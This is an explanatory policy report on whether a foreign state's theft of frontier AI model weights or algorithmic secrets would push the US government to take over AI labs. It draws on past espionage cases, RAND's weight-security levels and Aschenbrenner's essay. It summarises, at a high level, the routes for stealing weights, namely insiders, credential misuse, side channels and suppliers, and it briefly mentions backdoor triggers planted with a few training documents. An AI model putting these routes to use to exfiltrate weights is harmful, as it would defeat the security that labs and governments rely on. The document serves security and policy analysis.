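# Theft of frontier AI model weights by a foreign state as a trigger for government takeover

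## What can be stolen and what a government takeover would mean

Some forecasters expect that if a foreign state stole a leading American AI model, the US government would take control of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In this forecast, China or another state copies a lab's best model or the research secrets behind it. US officials then conclude that a private firm cannot guard a technology on which military and economic power depends, and the government begins to direct the lab's work or takes ownership of the lab.

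Governments can respond to a theft in milder ways than taking over the lab. They can prosecute or sanction the thief and leave the lab alone, or they can help the lab defend itself. The long record of foreign theft of American technology, and the shorter record of theft from AI companies, provide some evidence of whether the government tends to punish the thief, help the victim or take control of the victim. Interpreting that evidence depends on what was stolen, since some of a lab's secrets are much more valuable to a foreign state than others, and on how much control a government must gain for its response to count as a takeover.

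### Weights, algorithmic secrets and distillation

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) called models the "crown jewels" of the labs. She heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She explained that a thief with the weights has the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can also modify the model or build on it.

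The weights file is large, but a thief can move it. A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At full speed, a line of one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes.

Real models come close to this example. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, according to vLLM's deployment guide *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Newer formats use less space per parameter. The chipmaker AMD (2026) found that the later Kimi K3 stores 2.78 trillion parameters in about 1.56 terabytes, or slightly more than half a byte each. The same line would carry that file in about three and a half hours. Moonshot publishes the weights of both models. Toner estimated that the leading models in general take up several terabytes. Transferring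 five terabytes would take about eleven hours.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. They are in code, documents and people's heads, and Toner pointed out that a single sentence may be enough to convey one. The fullest treatment is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), in which RAND, an American research organization, tried to work out what protecting such knowledge would take. The report notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer one year behind in its methods but otherwise equal would need nearly three times the computing power to match its rival.

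A thief can use a model if it steals the weights, while stolen secrets help it build later models. The RAND study illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. A rival that obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

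The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee says was written hastily, Banerjee thinks the weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the lab made it. The post adds a plausible guess that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the lab's secrets too.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, chosen to suit the skills it wants, and trains a weaker model on the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model clean its training data or grade the weaker model's attempts. None of this requires access to the stronger model's weights. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper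 ones. The practice becomes contentious when a competitor does it against the provider's terms, as US labs have accused several Chinese firms of doing.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with smaller models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. On the mathematics test AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes very large gains for particular skills, especially where the copying lab has no full training pipeline of its own.

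No one has cleanly measured how much distillation helps. CNAS concedes that this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, Toner's statement that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale is sound, and it matters for the forecast. Distillation provides a faster route to a somewhat weaker model and leaves the developer to do the rest of the training, whereas a thief who copies the weights has the original model.

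Attackers can steal weights and algorithmic secrets through an insider, a network intrusion or a supplier. Toner cites a recent breach of a supplier, Mercor, which provides training data to leading US labs. Hackers took four terabytes of its data in April 2026. For algorithmic secrets, routes that rely on people deserve the most attention, because experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated them highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states.

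### What the thief still needs

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it. The smallest setup that vLLM lists for Kimi K2 is a cluster of 16 high-end Nvidia processors, and AMD fitted Kimi K3 onto eight of its own largest processors. These numbers are trivial for a state, and a few dozen such clusters might be enough for an intelligence service that wants a hacking tool. Serving a whole economy would take far more chips. China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which names chip manufacturing as the country's first bottleneck. The effect of a theft on the balance of power therefore depends heavily on whether the thief needs tens of copies or millions.

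A state that stole the weights would also need skilled engineers to run a model of this size across many processors. Turning a stolen training method into a working model would take more engineers, along with data and far more computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main qualification is that the value of a stolen insight depends on what its new owner can already do. A poorly equipped state could still sell the insight to a better equipped one.

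Stealing weights gives the thief one model, while the lab that lost them keeps working on the next. Epoch AI argues that even a rival that understood every innovation in a model on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use them, and that the leaders would pull further ahead in the meantime. The leaders also have more to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To stay level, a thief must therefore steal again, steal the lab's secrets too, or get a model good enough at AI research to speed up the thief's own work. Banerjee thinks theft benefits the thief most in the last case.

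### Why steal rather than wait or buy access

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. If that pattern holds, stealing a model would give China its capabilities only about half a year before Chinese companies matched them on their own. That head start may be decisive in a military crisis, but at other times it is not obviously worth a diplomatic rupture.

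Buying access is cheaper still, but it has drawbacks for a foreign government. American labs block their services in China, and China's internet controls block them too, so users there have to go through intermediaries. The provider can read the prompts and close the account, so military planners would not want to rely on it. The provider's safeguards also stay in place, whereas the holder of a stolen copy can train them away.

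Neither alternative works for a model that its developer withholds. Andrew Lohn made this argument on 30 April 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). He leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at the same Georgetown centre as Toner. Lohn said that China had until recently had limited reasons to steal AI, but that this was changing because the best models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in finding software flaws. Anthropic had just built such a model, Mythos, and had withheld it from general release. Lohn reasoned that since China could not try Mythos, it would have to steal the model to learn what Mythos could do. He added that companies with such models hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which would be worth stealing too.

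Restricting access to a model also prevents distillation, which requires outsiders to be able to query it. Keeping dangerous models from the public may therefore push a determined state from copying outputs towards stealing weights. The effect can be brief, however, because the extra reason to steal is weak while another lab sells a model with similar capabilities. Within days of Lohn's testimony, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos, and CNAS describes GPT-5.5 as available to customers through OpenAI and two cloud companies.

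Lohn called China's incentives "mixed". In his account, American companies race to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies try to reach many users with free models that are good enough for most purposes. The Chinese Communist Party distrusts foreign technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. It also has reason to fear hidden triggers, since researchers have shown that as few as 250 training documents can plant one in a model. Nobody could switch off a stolen copy from abroad, but it could still contain hidden triggers. Lohn's testimony shows that the motive for theft is growing, but not whether Beijing would think this particular theft worth the trouble.

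### Five degrees of state control

In public debate, people usually call the outcome "nationalization". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. The warning is justified, since people apply the word to anything from an inspection regime to the seizure of a company. A five-degree scale distinguishes the responses.

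1. The state penalizes the thief. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files while working at Google, under the Economic Espionage Act. Economic espionage, in US law, means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Trade sanctions belong here too, such as a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which nobody may export controlled goods and technology without a licence.

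2. The state offers labs help that they are free to refuse. The National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, has an AI Security Center that can warn companies of threats and receive their reports in return.

3. The state binds labs to security rules. The closest federal model comes from another industry: the Transportation Security Administration issues cybersecurity directives that pipeline and rail operators must obey, and it upheld them under both Biden and Trump.

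4. The state gives orders about particular models, or places officials inside labs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported.

5. The state directs a lab's work or owns the lab. An example has to come from outside AI: in 2009 the US Treasury took a majority of the shares in General Motors, which had gone bankrupt.

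Only the fifth degree is a government takeover. The third degree is a general rule that every large developer must follow, while the fourth is a decision about one company's product. A lab under a fourth-degree order may lose customers or have to delay a release, but its managers still choose the next project. At the fifth degree, the state makes that choice. A state that sets a lab's research programme by decree has taken it over, whoever owns the shares.

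Even the first degree is difficult, because the government can only penalise conduct that is an offence, and Lohn doubted whether the federal laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage clearly cover distillation. At the third degree, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already bind AI developers, but Lohn described their cybersecurity requirements as generic and abstract. He suggested that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to issue directives to AI companies as the transport agency does to pipeline operators.

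In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual tightening of state control that stops short of full ownership. It expected the US government to add controls as worries about national security grew, and to resort to total nationalization only if other measures were not enough. The term covers the middle of the scale because most of the measures the group listed fall under the third and fourth degrees, such as compulsory cybersecurity practices, security clearances for researchers, government approval of large training runs, and permanent liaison officers inside the labs. It excludes penalties on a foreign thief, which give the state no control over the lab. The term is loose at its edges, since the list ranges from monitoring to majority ownership, which is nationalization in the ordinary sense. A prediction of soft nationalization after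 a theft may therefore mean something quite different from a prediction of a takeover.

### Five conditions for a theft to cause a takeover

For the forecast to come true, five conditions must hold. First, the theft must succeed, meaning that the thief obtains weights or secrets that matter. This depends largely on the defences. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* follows a RAND report in sorting these into five security levels, from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states.

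Someone must also notice the theft. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that skilled intruders can copy the weights without altering the original, so a company might never learn of the theft. A thief who offered the stolen model to the public would reveal the theft, and Banerjee describes how a developer could recognize its own model by a secret passphrase built in beforehand. A state that used its copy in secret would not expose itself in this way.

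The next step is attribution, which means establishing who carried out the theft and for which state. An employee who walks out with files may be working for a foreign government, his own start-up or his next employer, and investigators may need years to determine which. The government must also treat the theft as an emergency. If it treats the theft as an ordinary crime, the case goes to prosecutors and moves at the speed of the courts. Finally, the government must respond by taking control of the lab rather than by punishing the thief, sending help or writing rules.

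All five conditions must hold, so together they are less likely than any one of them alone. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones were met, the chance that all five held would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

Each case below, from the atomic spies of the 1940s to the AI companies of 2026, has to pass the same five tests. A government may also tighten its control over a lab when no theft has occurred, because it fears one, because the model itself alarms officials, or because the armed forces want it. Such a case may show a good deal about how far a state is willing to go, but it is not evidence that theft led the state to act.

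## How earlier espionage cases changed US policy, 1946 to 2018

The United States lost valuable technology to foreign governments long before frontier AI labs existed. The US government responded differently to four cases, from the atomic bomb in 1946 to memory chips in 2018. In two of them, the secrets belonged to programmes the government already controlled.

### Gouzenko, Fuchs and the Atomic Energy Act

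In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with 109 documents on Soviet spying in the West, which exposed a ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. The public learned of the ring in February 1946, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project, leaked the story to the press. The historian Wellerstein writes in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that the ring did not much concern Groves, who had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But Congress was then deciding who should control atomic energy in peacetime, and a spy scare hurt the side that wanted less secrecy.

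On 20 December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* reports that the first draft tried to separate basic science, which researchers could publish freely, from related technical information, which the government would restrict. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the draft's ninth section was titled "Dissemination of Information" and called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality". Groves thought the bill too weak on security, according to a Department of Energy site history.

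The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August, was much stricter. A section on the "control" of information had replaced the one on dissemination, and the act listed such control among its main purposes. It created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or generating atomic power. Quist explains that information in this category is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works privately and has never dealt with the government. Officials do not have to classify it to make it secret, though they can release it. He judges that Congress has never imposed such far-reaching controls on any other subject.

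The sequence of changes somewhat supports the idea that the spy news mattered. In April, two months after the leak, a Senate committee added the Restricted Data clause and a committee that gave the military a formal voice. In June the House required the FBI to investigate every employee with access to Restricted Data and raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death. Wellerstein believes the scare made McMahon and his allies "change their tune a bit".

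Other factors also shaped the Atomic Energy Act. Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 could protect atomic information, and Quist writes that the spy news reinforced this doubt. The drafters had also struggled to draw a workable line between basic science and technical information. Wellerstein adds that the scientists who had campaigned against secrecy were losing momentum by the spring, and mostly wanted a law that did not put the military in charge. The spy scare probably made the Atomic Energy Act stricter, but Congress seems unlikely to have passed the December draft even without it.

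The government took charge of the bomb programme only after it had decided to pursue a weapon in earnest, and espionage did not prompt the move. Fear that Germany would build a bomb first drove the early work. In April 1940, when physicists were pressing for limits on publishing fission research, the federal committee on uranium showed no interest. An admiral who attended its meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and they did. President Roosevelt ordered faster work in October 1941, and the Army took over in June 1942.

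The May-Johnson bill, the Army's proposal for the peacetime programme, also provided for government control, and lawyers had drafted it before Gouzenko defected. By 1946, in Wellerstein's words, atomic energy was "already a de facto nationalized sector". The act transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so the programme remained at the fifth degree of state control after the spy scare. But the rules changed for people who worked in it or knew its secrets.

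A far more serious theft had gone unnoticed. In December 1946, four months after Truman signed the act, an Army codebreaker deciphered a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The government kept the discovery secret, so it could not have influenced public debate. Years later the same codebreaking effort led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, who confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

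Governments responded to the Fuchs case mainly by punishing spies. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, members of another part of the Soviet network. Wellerstein notes that American officials declassified the idea of implosion, the method of compressing a bomb's core, so that prosecutors could use it against the Rosenbergs, although they had once meant to keep it secret permanently. In 1954, four years after the exposure of perhaps the most damaging technology theft in American history, Congress loosened the state's control of the nuclear industry by allowing private companies to own reactors under licence. It did so to develop civilian nuclear power, but the result fits poorly with the takeover forecast.

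### Loral, Hughes and the satellite rules

From 1990 China launched American-built satellites on its Long March rockets, which are closely related to its intercontinental missiles. A rocket carrying a Hughes Electronics satellite exploded in January 1995, and another destroyed a Loral Space and Communications satellite in February 1996. Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong, and the companies' engineers may have taught China how to build better missiles by helping to find out.

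The Loral case involved meetings with Chinese engineers rather than a break-in. *China* (Kan, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how Loral chaired a committee to review China's account of the 1996 explosion. Four Chinese aerospace engineers attended the committee's first meeting, in California, and 22 Chinese participants attended the second, in Beijing. Committee members interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no US official present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee had given China a report before consulting the State Department, but denied passing on any significant technology.

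Hughes had worked with Chinese engineers on the earlier accident. The Defense Department later found that the company had shown the engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on a rocket's nose. Hughes replied that the Commerce Department had approved its report. Commerce had done so, but without consulting the State Department or the Defense Department.

*The New York Times* made the affair public in April 1998, when it reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Officials disagreed about the damage. A Pentagon study had concluded in 1997 that the help had harmed national security, while the CIA saw no proliferation concerns at the time. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, thought any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". China reported 27 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and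 the end of 2002. American help could explain that record, but so could the Chinese correcting their own mistakes. Loral maintained that the Chinese had traced the 1996 explosion to a bad solder joint by themselves.

Congress imposed new rules on the whole industry before the dispute ended, using the annual defence act that Clinton signed in October 1998. *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, moved all commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses to the State Department's Munitions List, so the law classed even television satellites as weapons.

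The act also changed how companies had to work with foreign launch providers outside NATO and other close allies:

- The Defense Department had to approve a plan for protecting technology before each export, and had to monitor every aspect of the launch. The companies paid for the monitors.
- Companies had to give the department advance notice of all meetings with the foreign launch provider.
- After a failed launch, companies needed a State Department licence to take part in the investigation, which Pentagon officials would also monitor.

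Each of these requirements addressed something that had gone wrong in 1995 or 1996. Moving the licences to the State Department is harder to explain that way. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* notes that Clinton had transferred them to Commerce in March 1996, after the accidents that started the affair, and that his critics were using the issue to portray his China policy as soft. But the critics had a case. Commerce already licensed some satellites before the transfer, and Kan records that three Hughes launches in 1995 and 1996 had no Pentagon monitors because the satellites did not need State Department licences.

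The companies lost a good deal of freedom. Commerce had weighed their commercial interests and worked to a 90-day timetable, while State Department reviews focused on security and foreign policy and had no deadline. Most firms in the industry complained of delays, and they now needed licences even for routine dealings with Japan and NATO countries. Clinton signed the act but objected that the transfer was unnecessary and could hamper the industry. The House had at first wanted to go further and ban all satellite exports to China.

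The act belongs at the third degree on the scale of state control, binding security rules. It went partway to the fourth by placing officials in the companies' meetings and at their launches, but the companies still decided what to build. The government also punished the companies directly. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Loral or Hughes.

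The broadest restriction, which treated every satellite as a munition, lasted 14 years. Congress repealed it in December 2012 and let the president decide which satellites needed such strict control, SpaceNews reported. The new law still prohibited satellite exports to China, according to LexBlog.

### The Cox Report, Wen Ho Lee and a new nuclear agency

The satellite affair led the House to set up a committee in 1998, under Representative Christopher Cox, to examine technology transfers to China. Its investigators came across evidence that China had also obtained information about American nuclear warheads. In 1995 a man had volunteered documents to the CIA, including a secret Chinese paper that contained design information on the W88, the most modern US warhead. The press began to report the story in January 1999. In May the declassified Cox Report concluded that China had stolen information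 on seven warheads and now had designs "on a par with our own".

The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a separate report on the suspected loss of nuclear secrets, notes, however, that the Cox committee believed Chinese intelligence had directed the man who supplied the documents. China may have wanted to advertise its arsenal or set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or it may have made a mistake.

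In April 1999, American intelligence agencies were confident that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and judged that this had "probably accelerated" its development of new warheads. They could not tell whether it had acquired blueprints, and they saw no new Chinese weapons in service as a result. A presidential advisory panel under the former senator Warren Rudman accepted this assessment and rejected both the alarming and the reassuring accounts. It found that in most cases the evidence supported "plausible inferences" about the source and scope of the spying but not "irrefutable proof". Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist at Stanford, called the Cox committee's allegations of nuclear theft largely unsupported, and a former member of the committee's staff replied that the proof was classified.

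The FBI's search for a culprit concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, although its own field office doubted in January 1999 that he was the prime suspect. Agents falsely told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and threatened him with execution. Los Alamos fired him in March. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information for copying files from the laboratory's secure system, but never with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologized to him.

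By then Congress had already held dozens of hearings and, in September 1999, passed a defence act that created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Department of Energy, to run the weapons programme. Rudman's panel had called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, and had recommended a similar change. The energy secretary kept overall authority, but his staff could no longer give orders to the agency's employees.

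Espionage was only part of the reason for this change. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) also cited decades of mismanagement and a long series of critical studies. The scandal gave reformers the votes they needed, and at one stage the Senate backed a new agency by 96 to 1.

Even after Clinton signed the act, his administration resisted it. He told his energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to act as head of the new agency, and Richardson planned to let department officials hold posts in both the department and the agency. A panel of the House committee objected that this would break the law. Fifteen years later, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a study ordered by Congress found that the reform had not produced the agency Congress intended.

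Congress may also have reorganized the wrong institutions, since nobody had traced the theft to the laboratories with certainty. The Congressional Research Service cites reports from October 2000 that investigators had turned to the Pentagon and its contractors after intelligence agencies concluded that China had taken more missile secrets than warhead secrets.

The scandal changed which officials supervised the weapons programme, but this was not a takeover. The programme had already been at the fifth degree for half a century. The government owned the weapons laboratories and paid outside organizations to operate them, with the University of California running Los Alamos and Livermore, and Lockheed Martin running Sandia. House members considered changing these contracts, but the final act left them in place.

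### Micron and Fujian Jinhua

In the last case, the victim was a private company that had not wanted to share its secrets. Micron, based in Idaho, is one of three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers. US prosecutors alleged that employees of its Taiwanese subsidiary took designs and manufacturing methods when they joined UMC, a chipmaker in Taiwan. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed Chinese company. The prosecutors valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

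Micron made the accusation public in December 2017, when it sued Jinhua and UMC. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, which cut it off from American chipmaking equipment. Commerce justified the decision by saying that Jinhua's output threatened to drive American suppliers of military components out of business. A few days later the Justice Department unsealed charges of economic espionage against Jinhua, UMC and three individuals.

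These measures belong to the first degree of state control, penalties on the alleged thief. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case. By then Jinhua had been on the Entity List, which does not require a conviction, for more than five years. Micron's American equipment suppliers lost Jinhua as a customer, but the government imposed no new security rules on Micron itself and placed no officials in its factories.

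### Why some victims came under control

Ownership explains much of the difference between these cases. The US government already owned the atomic programme and the weapons laboratories, so a theft could lead only to stricter secrecy or a new chain of command. Neither case shows whether espionage would lead the government to seize a private company, which limits their value as precedents for AI.

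Loral, Hughes and Micron are better guides because all three were private companies. Congress restricted the satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, because they had given the information away themselves, in meetings they had organized, and because the recipient also built nuclear missiles. Officials regarded them as the source of the leak, and the obvious way to stop China from learning more was to control the Americans who were teaching it. Officials saw Micron as the injured party. They could also hurt Jinhua effectively without restricting Micron, since a Chinese memory factory needed American machines.

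A frontier lab would resemble both Micron and the satellite makers. Like Micron, it would be a private victim with strong reasons to protect its secrets. But its models have military uses, as the satellite makers' knowledge did, and officials might blame the lab if it had ignored security warnings. Washington would also have fewer ways to punish the thief if it were a foreign intelligence service that already had enough chips. Under those conditions, the more likely precedent is the satellite rules, which were strict but stopped well short of a takeover.

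Congress passed the controls of 1946, 1998 and 1999 roughly six to nine months after the public learned of the spying, and each time it drew on existing ideas. McMahon's bill was already before the Senate when Groves leaked the Gouzenko story. The State Department had licensed most satellites until 1996, and critics had been proposing changes to the Energy Department for years. None of these episodes led to an emergency seizure, but they gave lawmakers the votes to do what some of them already wanted. The response to a stolen AI model may therefore depend heavily on which proposals are available when the news breaks.

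## 2023 to early 2025: the argument that theft would bring the state in

Between 2023 and early 2025, a proposal emerged for a government project to build the most advanced AI systems. Its supporters argued that private labs could not keep China from stealing their models. At first they had little public evidence of foreign theft, and the best-known incident involved a hacker whom nobody had connected to a state.

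### A break-in that OpenAI did not report

By April 2023 a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details of how the company designed its technology. The details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024. According to a Reuters summary in Carrier Management (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker therefore obtained some algorithmic secrets, or at least employees' discussion of them, but no weights.

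OpenAI executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 that the company's internal messaging system had been hacked, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, the company's reason was that the hacker had taken no user or partner data. Fortune (2024) adds that the hacker did not appear to have ties to a foreign government.

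The first reason makes sense for a company worried about its customers' privacy, but a foreign state would care much more about the design of the models. The second is better, though OpenAI decided who was responsible without the FBI, which knows far more about foreign intelligence services. OpenAI may well have been right. But a theft that the victim keeps secret cannot lead to a takeover, because officials cannot respond to a theft they have not heard of.

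The break-in also prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, to send the board a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, as Harris and Harris (2025) recount in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that has studied AI security for the US government. Aschenbrenner went on to write the best-known case for a government project.

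### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024) gave this debate most of its vocabulary. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They focused on weights partly because a lab can guard them more easily than its other secrets. The file is so large that a lab can monitor or limit copying, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. A model's architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it.

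The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking:

- running unauthorized code
- misusing someone's credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- getting round that system, for example through a poorly protected copy.

The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or to signals that leak from equipment, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or extortion of insiders. The methods range in cost from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to a military takeover of the site. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

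Experts then scored how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was a technology company with ordinary defences. RAND defined one security level for each class. It generally assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers |
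| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals, but much less about states. Several national security specialists told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The two highest levels, which matter most for the takeover forecast, therefore have the least public evidence behind them. RAND thought its estimates were more likely to understate the threat than to exaggerate it.

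At SL5, a lab would store its weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication at the hardware level, and inspect devices rigorously and often. It would formally verify the design of key components and add noise or delays to disguise signals that leak from its machines. These measures conflict with a lab's business, since customers expect to reach its models online at any hour. RAND concluded that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than the industry seemed likely to make, and that the work had to start immediately.

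Later writers have mostly made SL5 look harder to achieve. Harris and Harris point out that RAND's recommendations do not address training one model across several distant sites, or attacks meant to destroy a data centre rather than steal from it. A security expert who often works with the labs told them that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. RAND has since extended the levels to cover algorithmic insights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, asks which methods governments already use would suit AI companies. Some may not, because no government has had to protect a secret that millions of customers use every day.

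RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had already leaked and could no longer be contained. Meta's weights leaked in 2023, and those of the French company Mistral in 2024. No foreign state was known to be responsible for either leak, and neither led a government to take control of the company.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

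In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, but noted that it relied heavily on speculation and that its author had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses "AGI" for AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people, and "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than any human.

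One chapter of *Situational Awareness* deals with espionage, and a later one, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the government will take charge. Together they contain an argument with six premises:

1. AI will soon be a decisive weapon. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war.
2. A thief can take that lead. A finished model is a file, and the secrets behind it could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power to a rival.
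3. Once China understands this, its spies will make the labs their first priority, with billions of dollars and thousands of people.
4. A private company probably cannot withstand such an effort.
5. The government has the best chance of doing so, because it can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres and draw on the National Security Agency.
6. Officials will act once the danger is plain to them.

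He concluded that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

The figure in the second premise comes from Aschenbrenner's estimate that better methods improve training efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. In RAND's later study, the required computing power falls at close to the same rate. At that pace, two years of secret progress would multiply efficiency by ten, and four years by a hundred. But a lead of seven months, the average American lead since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, would only double it. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because secrets leak from the labs, which nobody outside China's intelligence services can easily test.

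The fourth premise rests heavily on one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal AGI weights after a private crash programme in security, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project would cut the chance below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, and he cites trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. His case for the state therefore depends on China making an all-out effort, which he believed it had not yet begun.

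Aschenbrenner expected the government to take control of the labs without force. He imagined defence contracts or a joint venture, with the labs agreeing "voluntarily" to merge and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The companies might keep private shareholders, but he expected the government to be "at the helm". This is effectively a takeover, the fifth degree on the scale of state control.

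Theft was only one of his reasons for a government project. He also thought that no chief executive should command a weapon of such power, that startups would cut corners on safety, and that only a government could organize allies and restrain rivals. He wrote that security alone is sufficient "in some sense" to make the project necessary, and that the discovery of Chinese infiltration was fairly likely to be a major factor in starting it. In his account of how the government would come to take AI seriously, however, that discovery is only a possibility, and it comes after frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. He also expected the government to step in if a lab built superintelligence, even if no one had stolen it.

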